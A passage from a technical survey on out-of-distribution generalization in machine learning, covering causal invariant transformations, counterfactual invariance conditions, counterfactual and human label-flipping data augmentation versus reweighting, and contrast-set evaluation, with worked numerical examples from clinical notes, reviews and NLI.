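In *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2022) also give a guarantee without assuming linearity, but theirs is not a bound. They assume that the outcome depends on the input only through a causal feature, plus noise independent of that feature. This rules out a confounder that influences the causal feature, which Akbar and colleagues allow. A causal invariant transformation is one that leaves the causal feature unchanged.

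Wang and colleagues need only a "causal essential set" of such transformations, whose members can be applied one after another to turn any input into any other input with the same causal feature. For example, rotation by one degree is enough to generate all rotations by whole degrees. They then consider all models whose output stays the same under every transformation in the set. They prove that a model with the lowest ordinary training error in this group, even on data from a single domain, has the lowest possible worst-case error across all distributions that share the causal mechanism.

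In the worked example, shifts of x₂ by any amount form an essential set. A model whose output never changes under these shifts must give x₂ a weight of zero, whereas noise of variance 9 left a weight of 0.10. The drawback is that the set must be complete. For cows, the transformations would have to cover every possible background and every change of light or camera that leaves the animal's shape the same. Akbar and colleagues' linear theorem guarantees only an improvement, but one useful direction is enough to get it.

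In practice, Wang and colleagues use whatever transformations they have and replace the strict requirement with a penalty added to the training error. In their method, RICE, the penalty is proportional to the largest difference between the model's output for an image and its outputs for the transformed copies. They tested RICE on a ten-digit version of Colored MNIST in which each digit had its own colours during training and random colours at test. The transformed copies were the original black-and-white images. Ordinary training on the coloured and black-and-white images together reached 13.3% accuracy, and RICE reached 96.9% with the same training images. Adding black-and-white copies without the penalty was probably not enough because colour still predicted the digit in every coloured training image. Copies in random colours would have been a fairer test of augmentation without a penalty.

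They also used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and trained a generator to translate images from one style to another. Ordinary training averaged 85.5% accuracy on the style left out of training. Adding the translated images raised this only to 85.7%, while RICE reached 88.4%. The penalty does not always help. When Akbar and colleagues ran RICE on the optical-device data, its average scores were between 0.959 and 0.974, worse than ordinary training. However, they gave it only a fraction of the original samples to make up for the extra copies it generates.

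## Training on counterfactual edits of a known attribute

RICE depends on a list of transformations. If the spurious feature has a name, such as the author of a text, one can require a model's output to stay the same without such a list. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to an attribute Z if

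f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

X(z) is the input as it would have been if the attribute had been z. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to predict diagnoses from clinical notes. X(z) is the note that caregiver z would have written about the same patient, and an invariant classifier gives the same diagnosis whichever caregiver writes the note. A classifier that always predicts "pneumonia" also satisfies the equation, so the aim is to find the most accurate predictor among the invariant ones.

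### Independence conditions

Hospitals rarely have two caregivers' versions of the same note, so an engineer usually can't check the equation directly. But invariance has consequences that an engineer can check in ordinary data, and Veitch and colleagues show that these consequences depend on the causal direction. An invariant predictor uses only X⊥, the part of the input that the attribute does not affect, such as the symptoms that any caregiver would record.

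Diagnosis from notes is anticausal, because the illness shapes the note. Caregiver and illness go together because hospitals direct patients with certain conditions to certain staff. Among patients with the same illness, though, X⊥ carries no information about the caregiver. An invariant predictor therefore satisfies

f(X) ⊥ Z | Y

which means that its output is independent of the attribute among examples with the same label.

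Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, give an example of causal prediction in which a model predicts whether readers will judge a product review helpful. The attribute Z is how upbeat the writer is. Some products attract upbeat people, who write upbeat reviews and also judge reviews generously. The condition here is f(X) ⊥ Z, without conditioning on Y. Across all reviews, upbeatness is independent of X⊥, which includes how well the review is argued, but the two become dependent among reviews with the same label. If readers judged a badly argued review helpful, they were probably generous, and products with generous readers tend to have upbeat reviewers.

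Imposing the wrong independence condition can greatly reduce accuracy. Suppose two caregivers write equally many notes, and 90% of one's patients and 10% of the other's have pneumonia. A perfect classifier predicts pneumonia at those same rates, so it satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z | Y but not f(X) ⊥ Z. A classifier that satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z must predict pneumonia at the same rate q for both caregivers. If q is between 0.1 and 0.9, it misclassifies at least 0.9 − q of the first caregiver's notes and q − 0.1 of the second's, so its overall error rate is at least 40%.

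Causal prediction also requires f(X) ⊥ Z | Y when two conditions hold. The attribute and label must be associated because of how examples were selected into the data, not because of a common cause. The attribute must also be "purely spurious", meaning that the rest of the input carries no further information about the label once X⊥ and Z are known.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) explains why f(X) ⊥ Z | Y is useful when conditions change. For example, if a classifier misses 8% of pneumonia cases no matter who writes the note, it will still miss 8% after the hospital reassigns its staff.

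### When the invariant predictor is also the best

A predictor with stable error could still have high error. For the anticausal graph, *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) proves that the best predictor based on X⊥ has the lowest error of all predictors whose error stays the same when the link between attribute and label changes. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) adds that this predictor has the lowest worst-case error of all classifiers.

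Their argument starts with a hospital that assigns caregivers at random. Writing style then carries no information about the illness, so the best classifier uses only X⊥. This classifier has the same error in every hospital that differs only in how caregivers are assigned. Any other classifier has at least as much error in the random hospital, so its worst-case error across hospitals cannot be lower. The proof assumes that X⊥ is fully recoverable from the text and that each illness has the same prevalence in every hospital.

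In the causal direction, an invariant predictor can fail badly. Suppose experts find detailed reviews helpful and short ones unhelpful, beginners judge the opposite way, and half of all reviews are detailed. Products for experts also attract writers with a terse tone. A model that ignores tone and predicts "helpful" for detailed reviews is invariant to tone. Its accuracy is 90% when 90% of readers are experts but only 10% when 10% are, although half of the reviews are helpful in both cases. Veitch and colleagues therefore need further conditions in this direction. For instance, when there is a hidden common cause, its effect on the label must simply add to the effect of X⊥.

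### Why independence is not enough

Since the independence conditions involve only observed data, an engineer can enforce them without edited examples and needs to know only the attribute of each training example. Veitch et al. and Makar et al. both add a penalty called the maximum mean discrepancy to the training error. It measures how much the distribution of a model's outputs or internal features differs between attribute values.

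A model can satisfy the independence condition without being invariant. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives a minimal example, adapted here to the hospital. For a random half of patients, a classifier predicts pneumonia exactly when caregiver A wrote the note, and for the other half exactly when caregiver B did. The classifier predicts pneumonia for 50% of each caregiver's notes, so its output is independent of the caregiver. Yet changing the caregiver would change the prediction for every patient.

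Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often a non-constant yes-or-no predictor would change its answer. The observed rates can limit this, however. If the classifier answers "pneumonia" for 10% of each caregiver's notes, changing the caregiver can alter at most 20% of its answers. *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors* (Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues, 2022) gives criteria under which a conditional independence does guarantee invariance, but these require additional assumptions about the equations that generate the data.

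Fawkes and Evans also show that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a predictor is invariant only if it uses no variable that the attribute influences. If the attribute influences every input, only constant predictors are invariant. A caregiver influences every word of a note, which suggests that exact invariance may be unachievable for text. But "almost all" refers to models with arbitrary probabilities, and caregivers deliberately record the same facts in different words, so real notes may be closer to the exceptions.

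Edited examples address invariance directly by showing the model the same case with different attribute values. Wang and Veitch prove that training on label-preserving edits yields the most accurate invariant predictor if the edits cover every value of the attribute and the attribute is purely spurious. The attribute need not be purely spurious if training also forces the model to give the same output for every edit of a case. Both results hold regardless of causal direction, so an engineer with perfect edits does not have to choose between enforcing f(X) ⊥ Z and f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

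### Writing the note another caregiver would have written

Feder, Wald and colleagues try to produce such edits for text. Their graph has the same shape as Ilse and colleagues', but the illness Y replaces the animal and the caregiver Z replaces the landscape. The association between Y and Z may change arbitrarily at test time. With N patients and K caregivers, the method creates one version of each note per caregiver and minimises the average error over all N × K versions. If the versions are exact, this simulates an intervention that assigns caregivers uniformly at random.

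It is hard to change a note's style without changing its facts. Suppose one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the readings. A language model that has seen only this caregiver's notes may treat the readings as part of the style and add made-up readings to another patient's note. Feder, Wald and colleagues therefore use auxiliary data, such as medications, laboratory results and vital signs, which are needed only during training. They assume that, among patients with the same auxiliary data, the choice of caregiver is unrelated to what each caregiver would have written. They also need some notes from every caregiver for every kind of patient.

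For clinical notes they adapt difference-in-differences, a method that economists use to estimate the effect of a policy by comparing changes over time in places with and without it. They represent each note as a vector of numbers computed by a language model, and proceed in three steps:

1. For patient i, take the vector of a progress note written before discharge.
2. Find a similar patient j who had the same caregiver at that earlier stage, but whose discharge summary came from caregiver z.
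3. Add the change between patient j's two notes to patient i's progress note:

x̂ᵢ(z) = xᵢ,pre + (xⱼ − xⱼ,pre)

For example, if patient i's progress note is (2, 1), and patient j's notes went from (3, 1) to (4, 5), the estimate is (3, 5). The change in patient j's notes also reflects whatever else happened to patient j between them, such as a recovery. The method works only if patient i's notes would have changed in the same way under caregiver z, so the two patients must be well matched.

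For restaurant reviews, the language model GPT-4 instead rewrote each review in the style of another with a matching rating. The two reviews differed in the spurious attribute, whether they mentioned the food.

### Comparison with reweighting

A simpler remedy leaves the texts alone and gives more weight to rare combinations of label and attribute. Each example gets the weight

w = P(y) P(z) / P(y, z)

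so that label and attribute are independent in the weighted data. With unlimited data, reweighting finds the same classifier as perfect augmentation. With limited data, it depends heavily on a few examples.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 notes, half of them about pneumonia. Caregiver A wrote 98% of the pneumonia notes and caregiver B wrote 98% of the others.

| Notes | Number | Weight of each | Total weight | Number after augmentation |
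|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, by A | 490 | 0.51 | 250 | 500 |
| Pneumonia, by B | 10 | 25 | 250 | 500 |
| Other, by A | 10 | 25 | 250 | 500 |
| Other, by B | 490 | 0.51 | 250 | 500 |

Under reweighting, 20 notes carry half the total weight. The mean squared weight is 12.8, so averages estimated from the 1,000 notes are about as precise as averages from 1,000 / 12.8 = 78 equally weighted ones. If B's ten pneumonia patients all happened to be elderly, the classifier could learn to associate age with pneumonia. Augmentation adds a version of every note in the other caregiver's style, so all 500 pneumonia patients appear in B's style with equal weight.

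Feder, Wald and colleagues compare error bounds for augmentation and reweighting. The main sampling term is proportional to √(1/N) for augmentation and to √(2d/N) for reweighting, where N is the number of original notes and d is the mean squared weight. In the example, the reweighting term is about five times larger. Their printed formula for d swaps the two distributions, which would give 1.9 here instead of 12.8. The extra versions don't count towards N because they add knowledge about how style affects text but no new patients.

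The bound for augmentation also includes the average distance between the generated and the true counterfactual texts. If the generator is systematically wrong, more data does not remove this error, whereas the error of reweighting keeps shrinking as data is added.

The comparison somewhat favors augmentation because it takes the generator as given. Because the matching here includes the diagnosis, the generator has to learn how B writes about pneumonia from the same ten notes that reweighting relies on. But a language model that can already imitate a style from a few samples presumably needs fewer notes than a classifier does.

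Makar and colleagues reduce the variance of reweighting by combining it with the maximum mean discrepancy penalty. In the reweighted data, the illness no longer depends on the caregiver, so f(X) ⊥ Z is the right condition to impose. They show that applying the penalty without the weights biases the model, as in the example with 40% errors.

### Results on notes and reviews

Feder, Wald and colleagues trained on MIMIC-III, a collection of over two million notes from intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, and tested on records from other sources. In the first task, finding medical conditions in the text, their augmentation raised precision by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8 compared with ordinary training of the same language model. It also beat reweighting, the discrepancy penalty, Arjovsky and colleagues' invariant risk minimisation, and a method that minimises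 the error of the worst-off group. The methods ranked similarly in the second task, dividing notes into sections. Naive augmentation, which asks a language model for more examples without matching, was the only method that helped on new notes from the training hospital, and its gain was small.

A third task was to detect personal details left in notes after names, dates and other identifiers were removed. The table gives the F1 score for this task, which combines precision and recall, and accuracy on the restaurant reviews. "Matched augmentation" pairs reviews with the same ratings but does not require them to differ in whether they mention food.

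| Method | Personal details, other hospitals (F1) | Reviews, original data | Reviews, spurious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.9 | 85% | 64% |
| Reweighting | 70.0 | 84% | 68% |
| Reweighting with penalty | 69.6 | not reported | not reported |
| Naive augmentation | 66.5 | 80% | 62% |
| Matched augmentation | not reported | 84% | 70% |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 71.9 | 84% | 75% |

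On personal details, the lead over reweighting is only 1.9 points. The clinical tests are also harder than the theory assumes. A new hospital has different caregivers, patients and record-keeping, while the theory covers only a different assignment of the same caregivers. The improvement is encouraging, but the theorem does not explain all of it.

The spurious version of the reviews is closer to the theory. Feder, Wald and colleagues selected reviews so that mentioning food correlated at 0.72 with the rating. Counterfactual augmentation gained 11 points over ordinary training and 7 over reweighting, but lost one point on the original data. It also produced 2,537 rewritten reviews, against 926 for matched augmentation and 1,000 for naive augmentation, so the number of copies may account for part of its lead over those two.

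### Poor counterfactuals

To test how accurate the edits must be, Feder, Wald and colleagues generated artificial data with two classes and eight attribute values. Each example had 10 causal dimensions and 300 spurious ones. A perfect edit moves the spurious dimensions from the average for one attribute value to the average for another. Corrupted edits moved them only a random fraction of the way, with the fraction centred on a chosen number.

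With 600 training examples, corrupted edits lowered accuracy when the spurious correlation was strong, but reweighting was preferable only when the corruption was severe. A second experiment varied the number of examples. The augmented models levelled off as the data grew, while reweighting kept improving and eventually overtook the models whose edits went only about 20% of the way. The best result was 84.9%, from edits that went about 30% of the way with 1,999 examples. A classifier trained on the causal dimensions alone reached 93.4%.

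These edits were weak, but they did not change the causal dimensions. A language model rewriting a note might omit a symptom, and this experiment does not measure how much damage that would do.

### Guarantees for invariant predictors

Counterfactual edits can also correct a model after training. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) edit each test input to take each value of the attribute in turn, then average the model's predictions. They prove that, for the same anticausal graph and with perfect edits, this average equals the best invariant predictor if each attribute value is weighted by its probability given X⊥ in the training data.

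Suppose that the chance of label 1 given X⊥ alone is 80%, and that one of two attribute values appears in 95% of examples with label 1 and 5% of those with label 0. An accurately trained model then gives label 1 a probability of 98.7% for the version with that value and 17.4% for the version with the other. The correct weights for averaging these two predictions are 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77 and 0.23, which recover the 80%. Equal weights give 58%. Matton and colleagues prove that fixed weights always rank the inputs in the right order, even though the probabilities are wrong.

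An experiment tested this method on six language models that judged whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct. The input included a user's opinion of the solution. In the fine-tuning data, the opinion was strongly associated with the right answer, and at test time the association was reversed. The score is the probability that a model ranks a random correct solution above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. When fine-tuning covered the whole text, models scored 0.06 on the unedited inputs and 0.70 when averaging with equal weights, about the same as fine-tuning on balanced data (0.69). When fine-tuning covered only the label, averaging scored 0.68 and fine-tuning on balanced data scored 0.79. The method also helped where nobody had planted the association, raising the score of models without any fine-tuning from 0.11 to 0.61.

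Fairness research has produced related guarantees for protected attributes such as gender. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) proves that combining the predictions for the actual and counterfactual inputs gives the best predictor under the fairness constraint. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) requires only that people with the same underlying ability have the same distribution of predictions in every group, so an individual's prediction may still change when their group is changed. Its formula ranks a student's predicted grade among those of students with the same group and ability, then averages the predictions at that rank across groups. If the 80th percentile is a grade of 14 in one group and 12 in another of equal size, a student at that rank in either group gets 13.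 With n samples, the bound on the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes about eight times as much data. The formula requires a known way to calculate each student's ability from the observed features.

*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends invariance to sets of possible answers that contain the true one with a chosen probability. The proof assumes that the input and the attribute together determine the background noise exactly. The sets were still approximately fair in experiments that relaxed this assumption.

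## Human edits that flip the label: the procedure and its results

Label-flipping edits don't require the engineer to know which attribute is spurious, whereas swapping one caregiver's style for another's does. An editor who turns a negative film review into a positive one has to know what makes a review positive, but can leave everything else alone, including spurious features that nobody has noticed. Kaushik and colleagues had people edit several thousand texts this way. The original examples and the edited copies together are called counterfactually augmented data (CAD).

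### The protocol

Kaushik and colleagues hired editors through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They admitted only US residents who had completed at least 500 jobs with an approval rate above 97%. Of the 713 workers who took part, 518 wrote edits that appear in the final data.

The first task was sentiment analysis, or classifying a text as positive or negative. The researchers took film reviews from IMDb, left out the longest fifth, and randomly drew 2,500, half positive and half negative. Two workers edited each review to fit the opposite label, keeping it coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. Over four weeks, the researchers inspected every edit and rejected about 2%. They dropped 60 reviews that had no acceptable edit and kept one edit at random for each of the others. This left 2,440 pairs, 1,707 of them for training.

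One reviewer called the film *Election* "a highly fascinating and thoroughly captivating thriller-drama". The editor changed this to "highly expected and thoroughly mind numbing" and put sarcastic quotation marks around "thriller-drama", but kept the title and the genre. In a review of a sports movie, another editor changed one of the "worst" scenes to one of the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

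Two editors of the same review seldom changed the same words. The researchers divided the number of positions both editors had changed by the number at least one had changed. This ratio averaged 25.5%, falling from 41.6% for the shortest reviews to 16.2% for the longest. An edited review is therefore one of many possible positive versions of the original.

The second task was natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The original pairs came from SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs written by crowd workers. Editors kept the premise and rewrote the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels. In separate jobs, editors rewrote the premise instead. For example, the premise "An elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair" entails that there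 is an elderly woman in a crowd. Changing "woman" to "person" in the premise makes the pair neutral.

Three other workers checked each edited pair. The researchers settled any disagreements and discarded about 9% of the data. *PairCFR* (2024), which reuses the collection, reports 2,266 originals with four edits each, or 9,064 edits. The training set has 1,666 originals and 6,664 edits.

### Why the correlation breaks although the word stays

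Linear classifiers, which add up one weight per word, treated "horror" as a sign of a negative review when Kaushik and colleagues trained them on the originals. As an illustration, suppose that 100 reviews contain the word, 80 of them negative and 20 positive, and that editors flip every review but keep the word:

| Reviews containing "horror" | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 80 | 20 |
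| Edited copies | 20 | 80 |
| Together | 100 | 100 |

In the combined data, "horror" no longer predicts the label. "Terrible" still does, because editors have to remove it from negative reviews to make them positive and may add it to positive reviews to make them negative.

The editors don't need to suspect that "horror" is spurious, but they must keep it as often when they make a negative review positive as when they make a positive review negative. If they dropped it while rewriting 30 of the 80 negative reviews, the word would appear in 100 negative and 70 positive reviews, so 59% of the reviews containing it would still be negative.

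The edited copies reverse the correlation, which helps explain why training on them alone is not enough. A linear classifier trained on 1,707 originals scored 80.0% on original test reviews and 51.0% on edited ones. Training on the edited copies instead gave 58.3% and 91.2%. Training on both gave 83.7% and 87.3%.

A model could still use "horror" if it could tell edited reviews from originals. It could then read the word as negative in one group and positive in the other. Kaushik and colleagues tested for this with BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers train further for specific tasks. BERT told edited reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, so a model could partly rely on this method for film reviews. On the NLI pairs, BERT did about as well as always answering "edited".

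*Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) gives two causal readings of the procedure. In the causal direction, the editor intervenes on the causal features. In the anticausal direction, the researcher intervenes on the reviewer's opinion, and the editor writes the review that would have followed. The paper also offers an explanation based on noise in the features.

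### Results for sentiment

To separate the effect of the edits from the effect of more data, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues compared models trained on 3,400 original reviews with models trained on 1,700 originals and their 1,700 edits. They tested the models on Amazon product reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews.

They also tried replacing the human editors with style-transfer programs, which here try to change a text's sentiment while keeping its content. The four programs came from research groups led by Hu, Li, Sudhakar and Madaan between 2017 and 2020. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent.

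| Training data | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 80.0 | 72.6 | 84.3 |
| Originals and human edits (CAD) | 83.3 | 82.8 | 86.6 |
| Originals and Hu's program | 78.4 | 79.2 | 84.7 |
| Originals and Li's program | 61.8 | 62.7 | 77.1 |
| Originals and Sudhakar's program | 77.2 | 72.5 | 84.5 |
| Originals and Madaan's program | 71.3 | 79.3 | 78.8 |

The human edits improved accuracy on all three sources. They also beat the programs' output in all 48 comparisons, counting those with three other classifiers. The programs' output beat additional originals in only 8 of the 48, so flipping the label is evidently not enough if the rewriting is poor.

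The large gain on Twitter depends partly on the test set. In the first study, where the tweets were not evenly split between positive and negative, CAD raised BERT's accuracy by 3.6 points, from 79.3% to 82.9%. In the later study, which balanced the test sets, the gain was 10.2 points. On IMDb itself, BERT was slightly less accurate with CAD (88.5%) than with an equal number of originals (90.2%).

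Original reviews cost less than the same number of edited ones, because film sites supply them almost free, with star ratings that serve as labels. When trained on 19,000 original reviews, BERT scored 93.2% on original test reviews and 88.3% on edited ones. Adding the 1,707 edited reviews to the training set raised the score on edited test reviews to 93.9% and left the score on originals unchanged.

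### Results for natural language inference

On the NLI data, the edits weakened a well-known shortcut. Crowd workers who write hypotheses develop habits of wording that reveal the label, so a model can often predict it without the premise. Given only hypotheses, a small neural network trained on 8,300 original pairs classified 60.2% of SNLI test pairs correctly, compared with 44.0% for one trained on the same number of CAD pairs. Always choosing the most common label gives 34.7%.

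BERT, which received both sentences as input, improved most on pairs with an edited premise. Its accuracy on these was 44.6% after training on 8,300 original pairs and 64.6% after training on CAD. Accuracy rose from 66.1% to 69.6% on pairs with an edited hypothesis and fell from 77.8% to 73.5% on ordinary SNLI pairs.

These gains did not carry over to a test without edits. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on three sets:

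- the 8,300 CAD pairs
- 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, in five different random samples
- the 1,700 originals from which the CAD pairs came

The researchers made 20 training runs per training set with varying settings, and compared median accuracy on the 20,000 validation pairs of MNLI, which has the same task but takes its premises from ten sources of text instead of scene descriptions. The CAD models did better than those trained on the 1,700 originals, but no better than those trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. The edits therefore helped, but no more than new examples would have. CAD and ordinary data also gave about equal results on most of the test sets for particular kinds of reasoning, though CAD did worse on one about negation.

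Part of the reason may be that edited copies repeat much of their originals. The CAD set contains 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of equal size and 21,500 in the 1,700 originals.

Another possible reason is that the spurious cues still predict the label on MNLI, because workers wrote its hypotheses in much the same way as SNLI's. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, collected a new dataset using the MNLI procedure. A model trained only on the new dataset's hypotheses reached 52.2% accuracy on MNLI, where guessing gives about a third. If SNLI's cues also transfer, a model that stops using them loses some accuracy on MNLI, which could cancel what it gains from making better use of the premise.

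### Question answering and the cost of an edit

If an edit is worth about as much as a new example, the case for editing depends on whether it costs less. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) studied this in *More Bang for Your Buck* with BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Workers changed up to four terms in a question to try to flip the answer, and kept editing until a RoBERTa model had low confidence in the correct answer to the new question. Other workers then answered the questions, and the researchers removed any that were ambiguous or that the passage did not answer. They obtained 17,000 questions from the original 4,000.

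Let r be the cost of an edit divided by the cost of a new question. If each original and its edits form a cluster of c questions, then C clusters cost

b = (1 + (c − 1)r) × C

where b is the budget, measured in new questions. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question and estimated that a new one would cost $0.60, so r is one third. A cluster of four then costs as much as two new questions. A budget of 1,500 buys 750 clusters, or 3,000 questions, instead of 1,500 separate ones. At r = 0.6 it buys about 2,140 questions, and at r = 1 there is no gain in number.

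At r = one third, the clusters gave results about 10% better on questions that experts had edited and 5% better on MultiRC, which has passages from other domains. The advantage remained up to about r = 0.6. At equal cost, clusters and separate questions were about equally good on two of the three test sets, which agrees with the NLI result. The estimates are rough because the test sets had only 339 and 260 questions. With 260 questions, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points.

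Editing may not save as much on other tasks. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 per edit and $0.15 per check, or $10,778 in all. Their workers spent about five minutes on each review and four on each NLI sentence. Bowman and colleagues tested whether editing saves time by having professional annotators produce three hypotheses for each premise, one per label. In one version, the annotators wrote from scratch, and in two others they were given sentences they could edit. All versions took three to four minutes per premise.

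The edited hypotheses gave away the label less often. A model that saw only hypotheses scored 40.4% when the boxes contained a copy of the premise, compared with 57.9% when they were empty. But the edited data was less useful for preparing a model for other language tasks. A RoBERTa model trained first on the 8,500 freely written pairs averaged 72.2 on eight such tasks, compared with 69.6 when trained first on the pairs edited from the premise and 67.3 without this first step. Annotators were not flipping the labels of existing pairs, as they do in CAD, so these results are better evidence about the drawbacks of editing than about the value of CAD.

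### Results for sexism and hate speech

In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to offensive posts. In their examples, "Females should not commentate on sport" becomes non-sexist when "AI" replaces "Females", and a post that calls immigrants the antithesis of hard work stops being hate speech when it is about "my brother" instead. The researchers kept the amount of training data constant by replacing half of the originals with edits. For sexism they replaced a quarter, because they only had edits from sexist to non-sexist.

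The table gives BERT's macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the two labels.

| Task | Same source: originals | Same source: CAD | Other source: originals | Other source: CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Sexism | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

In all three tasks, CAD lowered the score on posts from the training source and raised it on posts from other sources. One would expect this if the models had stopped using features that work only in the training source.

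The average score does not show a harmful side effect. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) tested similar models on posts that mention women, minorities or other groups, some hateful and some harmless. For sexism, one test set contained 1,046 harmless posts and 1,178 sexist ones. BERT wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless posts after ordinary training and 37% after training on CAD, or about 220 more posts. It also missed fewer of the sexist ones, 33% instead of 64%, or about 365 fewer. A platform that removes posts automatically might still reject that trade-off, because the harmless posts include people's reports of abuse they have suffered.

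The mechanism that neutralises "horror" here strengthens the link between gendered words and the sexist label. Editors often make a sexist post harmless by removing the gendered word, so the word's presence distinguishes the original from the edited version. Suppose 100 sexist posts contain "women" and editors replace it in each. The training data then gains 100 harmless posts without the word and none with it. "Women" is part of what makes those posts sexist, but mentioning women is not sexist in itself.

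False alarms for hate speech also increased on a similar set of posts, from 36% to 43%. The exception was HateCheck, a suite of test sentences for hate-speech detectors, on which CAD lowered BERT's false-alarm rate from 24% to 8%. BERT stopped flagging some friendly sentences about minorities, for example. Sen and colleagues suggest this happened because 55% of the hate-speech edits changed emotional words, and they recommend mixing several kinds of edit.

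### Edits as tests

Researchers also use label-flipping edits to test models. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends that the creators of a data set edit some of its test examples by hand. A contrast set for a test example x consists of similar inputs x′, each with its correct label y′, which usually differs from the label of x. A model is consistent on the set if it labels every member correctly.

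Consistency, the share of pairs in which a classifier labels both reviews correctly, is a stricter measure than accuracy. A classifier that uses only the words the editor left unchanged gives a review and its label-flipped edit the same label, so it gets exactly one of them right. Its accuracy across pairs is 50%, and its consistency is zero. The linear classifier that scored 80.0% on originals and 51.0% on edits must have used some of the edited words, because otherwise it would have scored 20% on the edits. Its consistency was between 31% and 51%.

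Gardner and colleagues created contrast sets for ten data sets, including IMDb reviews and BoolQ. Producing 1,000 edited examples took one person about a week, though the effort varied greatly between tasks. The models they tested did much worse on the edited examples than on the original test examples, by up to 25%.

A low score on a contrast set shows that a model has not learned the task, at least near those examples. A high score is much weaker evidence that the model has learned it, because the model may pass all the experts' edits and fail on others. Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets "only have negative predictive power", because nobody can write down every input close to a given example.

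A high score means even less when the model has trained on edits of the same kind, since it can learn the editors' habits. BERT trained on CAD scored 95.1% on edited film reviews but only 88.5% on originals, which suggests that the edits had become the easier test. Gardner and colleagues therefore advise against supplying such edits for training, and Sen and colleagues kept edits out of their test sets. The same problem appears in NLI, where CAD raised accuracy on edited premises by 20 points but did no better than ordinary data on MNLI.

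### Language models as editors

Most of these results come from BERT and RoBERTa, which date from 2018 and 2019. Even among the older models, better pretraining left a smaller drop in accuracy for the edits to fix. When trained on 1,707 original reviews, the linear classifier was 29 points less accurate on edited test reviews than on original ones, while BERT was 5 points less accurate. Current language models can judge a film review from an instruction alone, without a training set in which horror films have bad reviews, but their pretraining text may contain the same correlation.

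Recent work also uses language models to make the edits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) let a model make larger changes than the minimal edits Kaushik and colleagues had asked for, and in some settings the results were better than with human edits. For harmful language, *People Make Better Edits* (2023) favors human edits, as its title indicates. *SALAD* (2025) uses a simple prompt that lists the kinds of word most important for the label, and for NLI it only swaps entailment and contradiction.

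*CoBA* (Jin, Choi et al., 2025) compares machine and human edits directly. In its method, a language model breaks a text into short subject-verb-object statements, and several classifiers vote on which words determine the label. The language model then changes the statements containing those words and writes a new text, which may differ considerably from the original. The table gives percentage accuracy on test data from the same source. ModernBERT is a newer model of the same type as BERT.

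| Training data | BERT, IMDb | BERT, SNLI | ModernBERT, IMDb | ModernBERT, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 91.5 | 86.2 | 94.1 | 88.3 |
| Human edits | 93.2 | 88.0 | 97.2 | 91.2 |
| Machine edits (CoBA) | 95.4 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 91.0 |

The machine edits were about two points better than the human ones with BERT and slightly worse with ModernBERT. Jin and colleagues add their new texts to the originals, whereas the earlier studies replaced originals with edits. This probably explains why accuracy on the same source rose in their study but fell in the earlier ones.

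They also tested BERT on the human-edited reviews and report 52.3% without augmentation and 87.2% with CoBA. The 52.3% is surprisingly low, since Kaushik and colleagues' BERT scored 82.2% on human-edited reviews after training on only 1,707 originals. CoBA's true benefit is therefore probably much smaller than the reported 35 points.

Language models make edits almost free. When Khashabi and colleagues treated edits as free and kept the number of original questions fixed, accuracy rose as the clusters grew from one question to four. With edits this cheap, the main constraint is their quality, which human edits can still help check. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), for example, trains classifiers on model-written edits in several languages and uses Kaushik and colleagues' NLI edits as a test set.

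## Noise in causal and spurious features as an explanation

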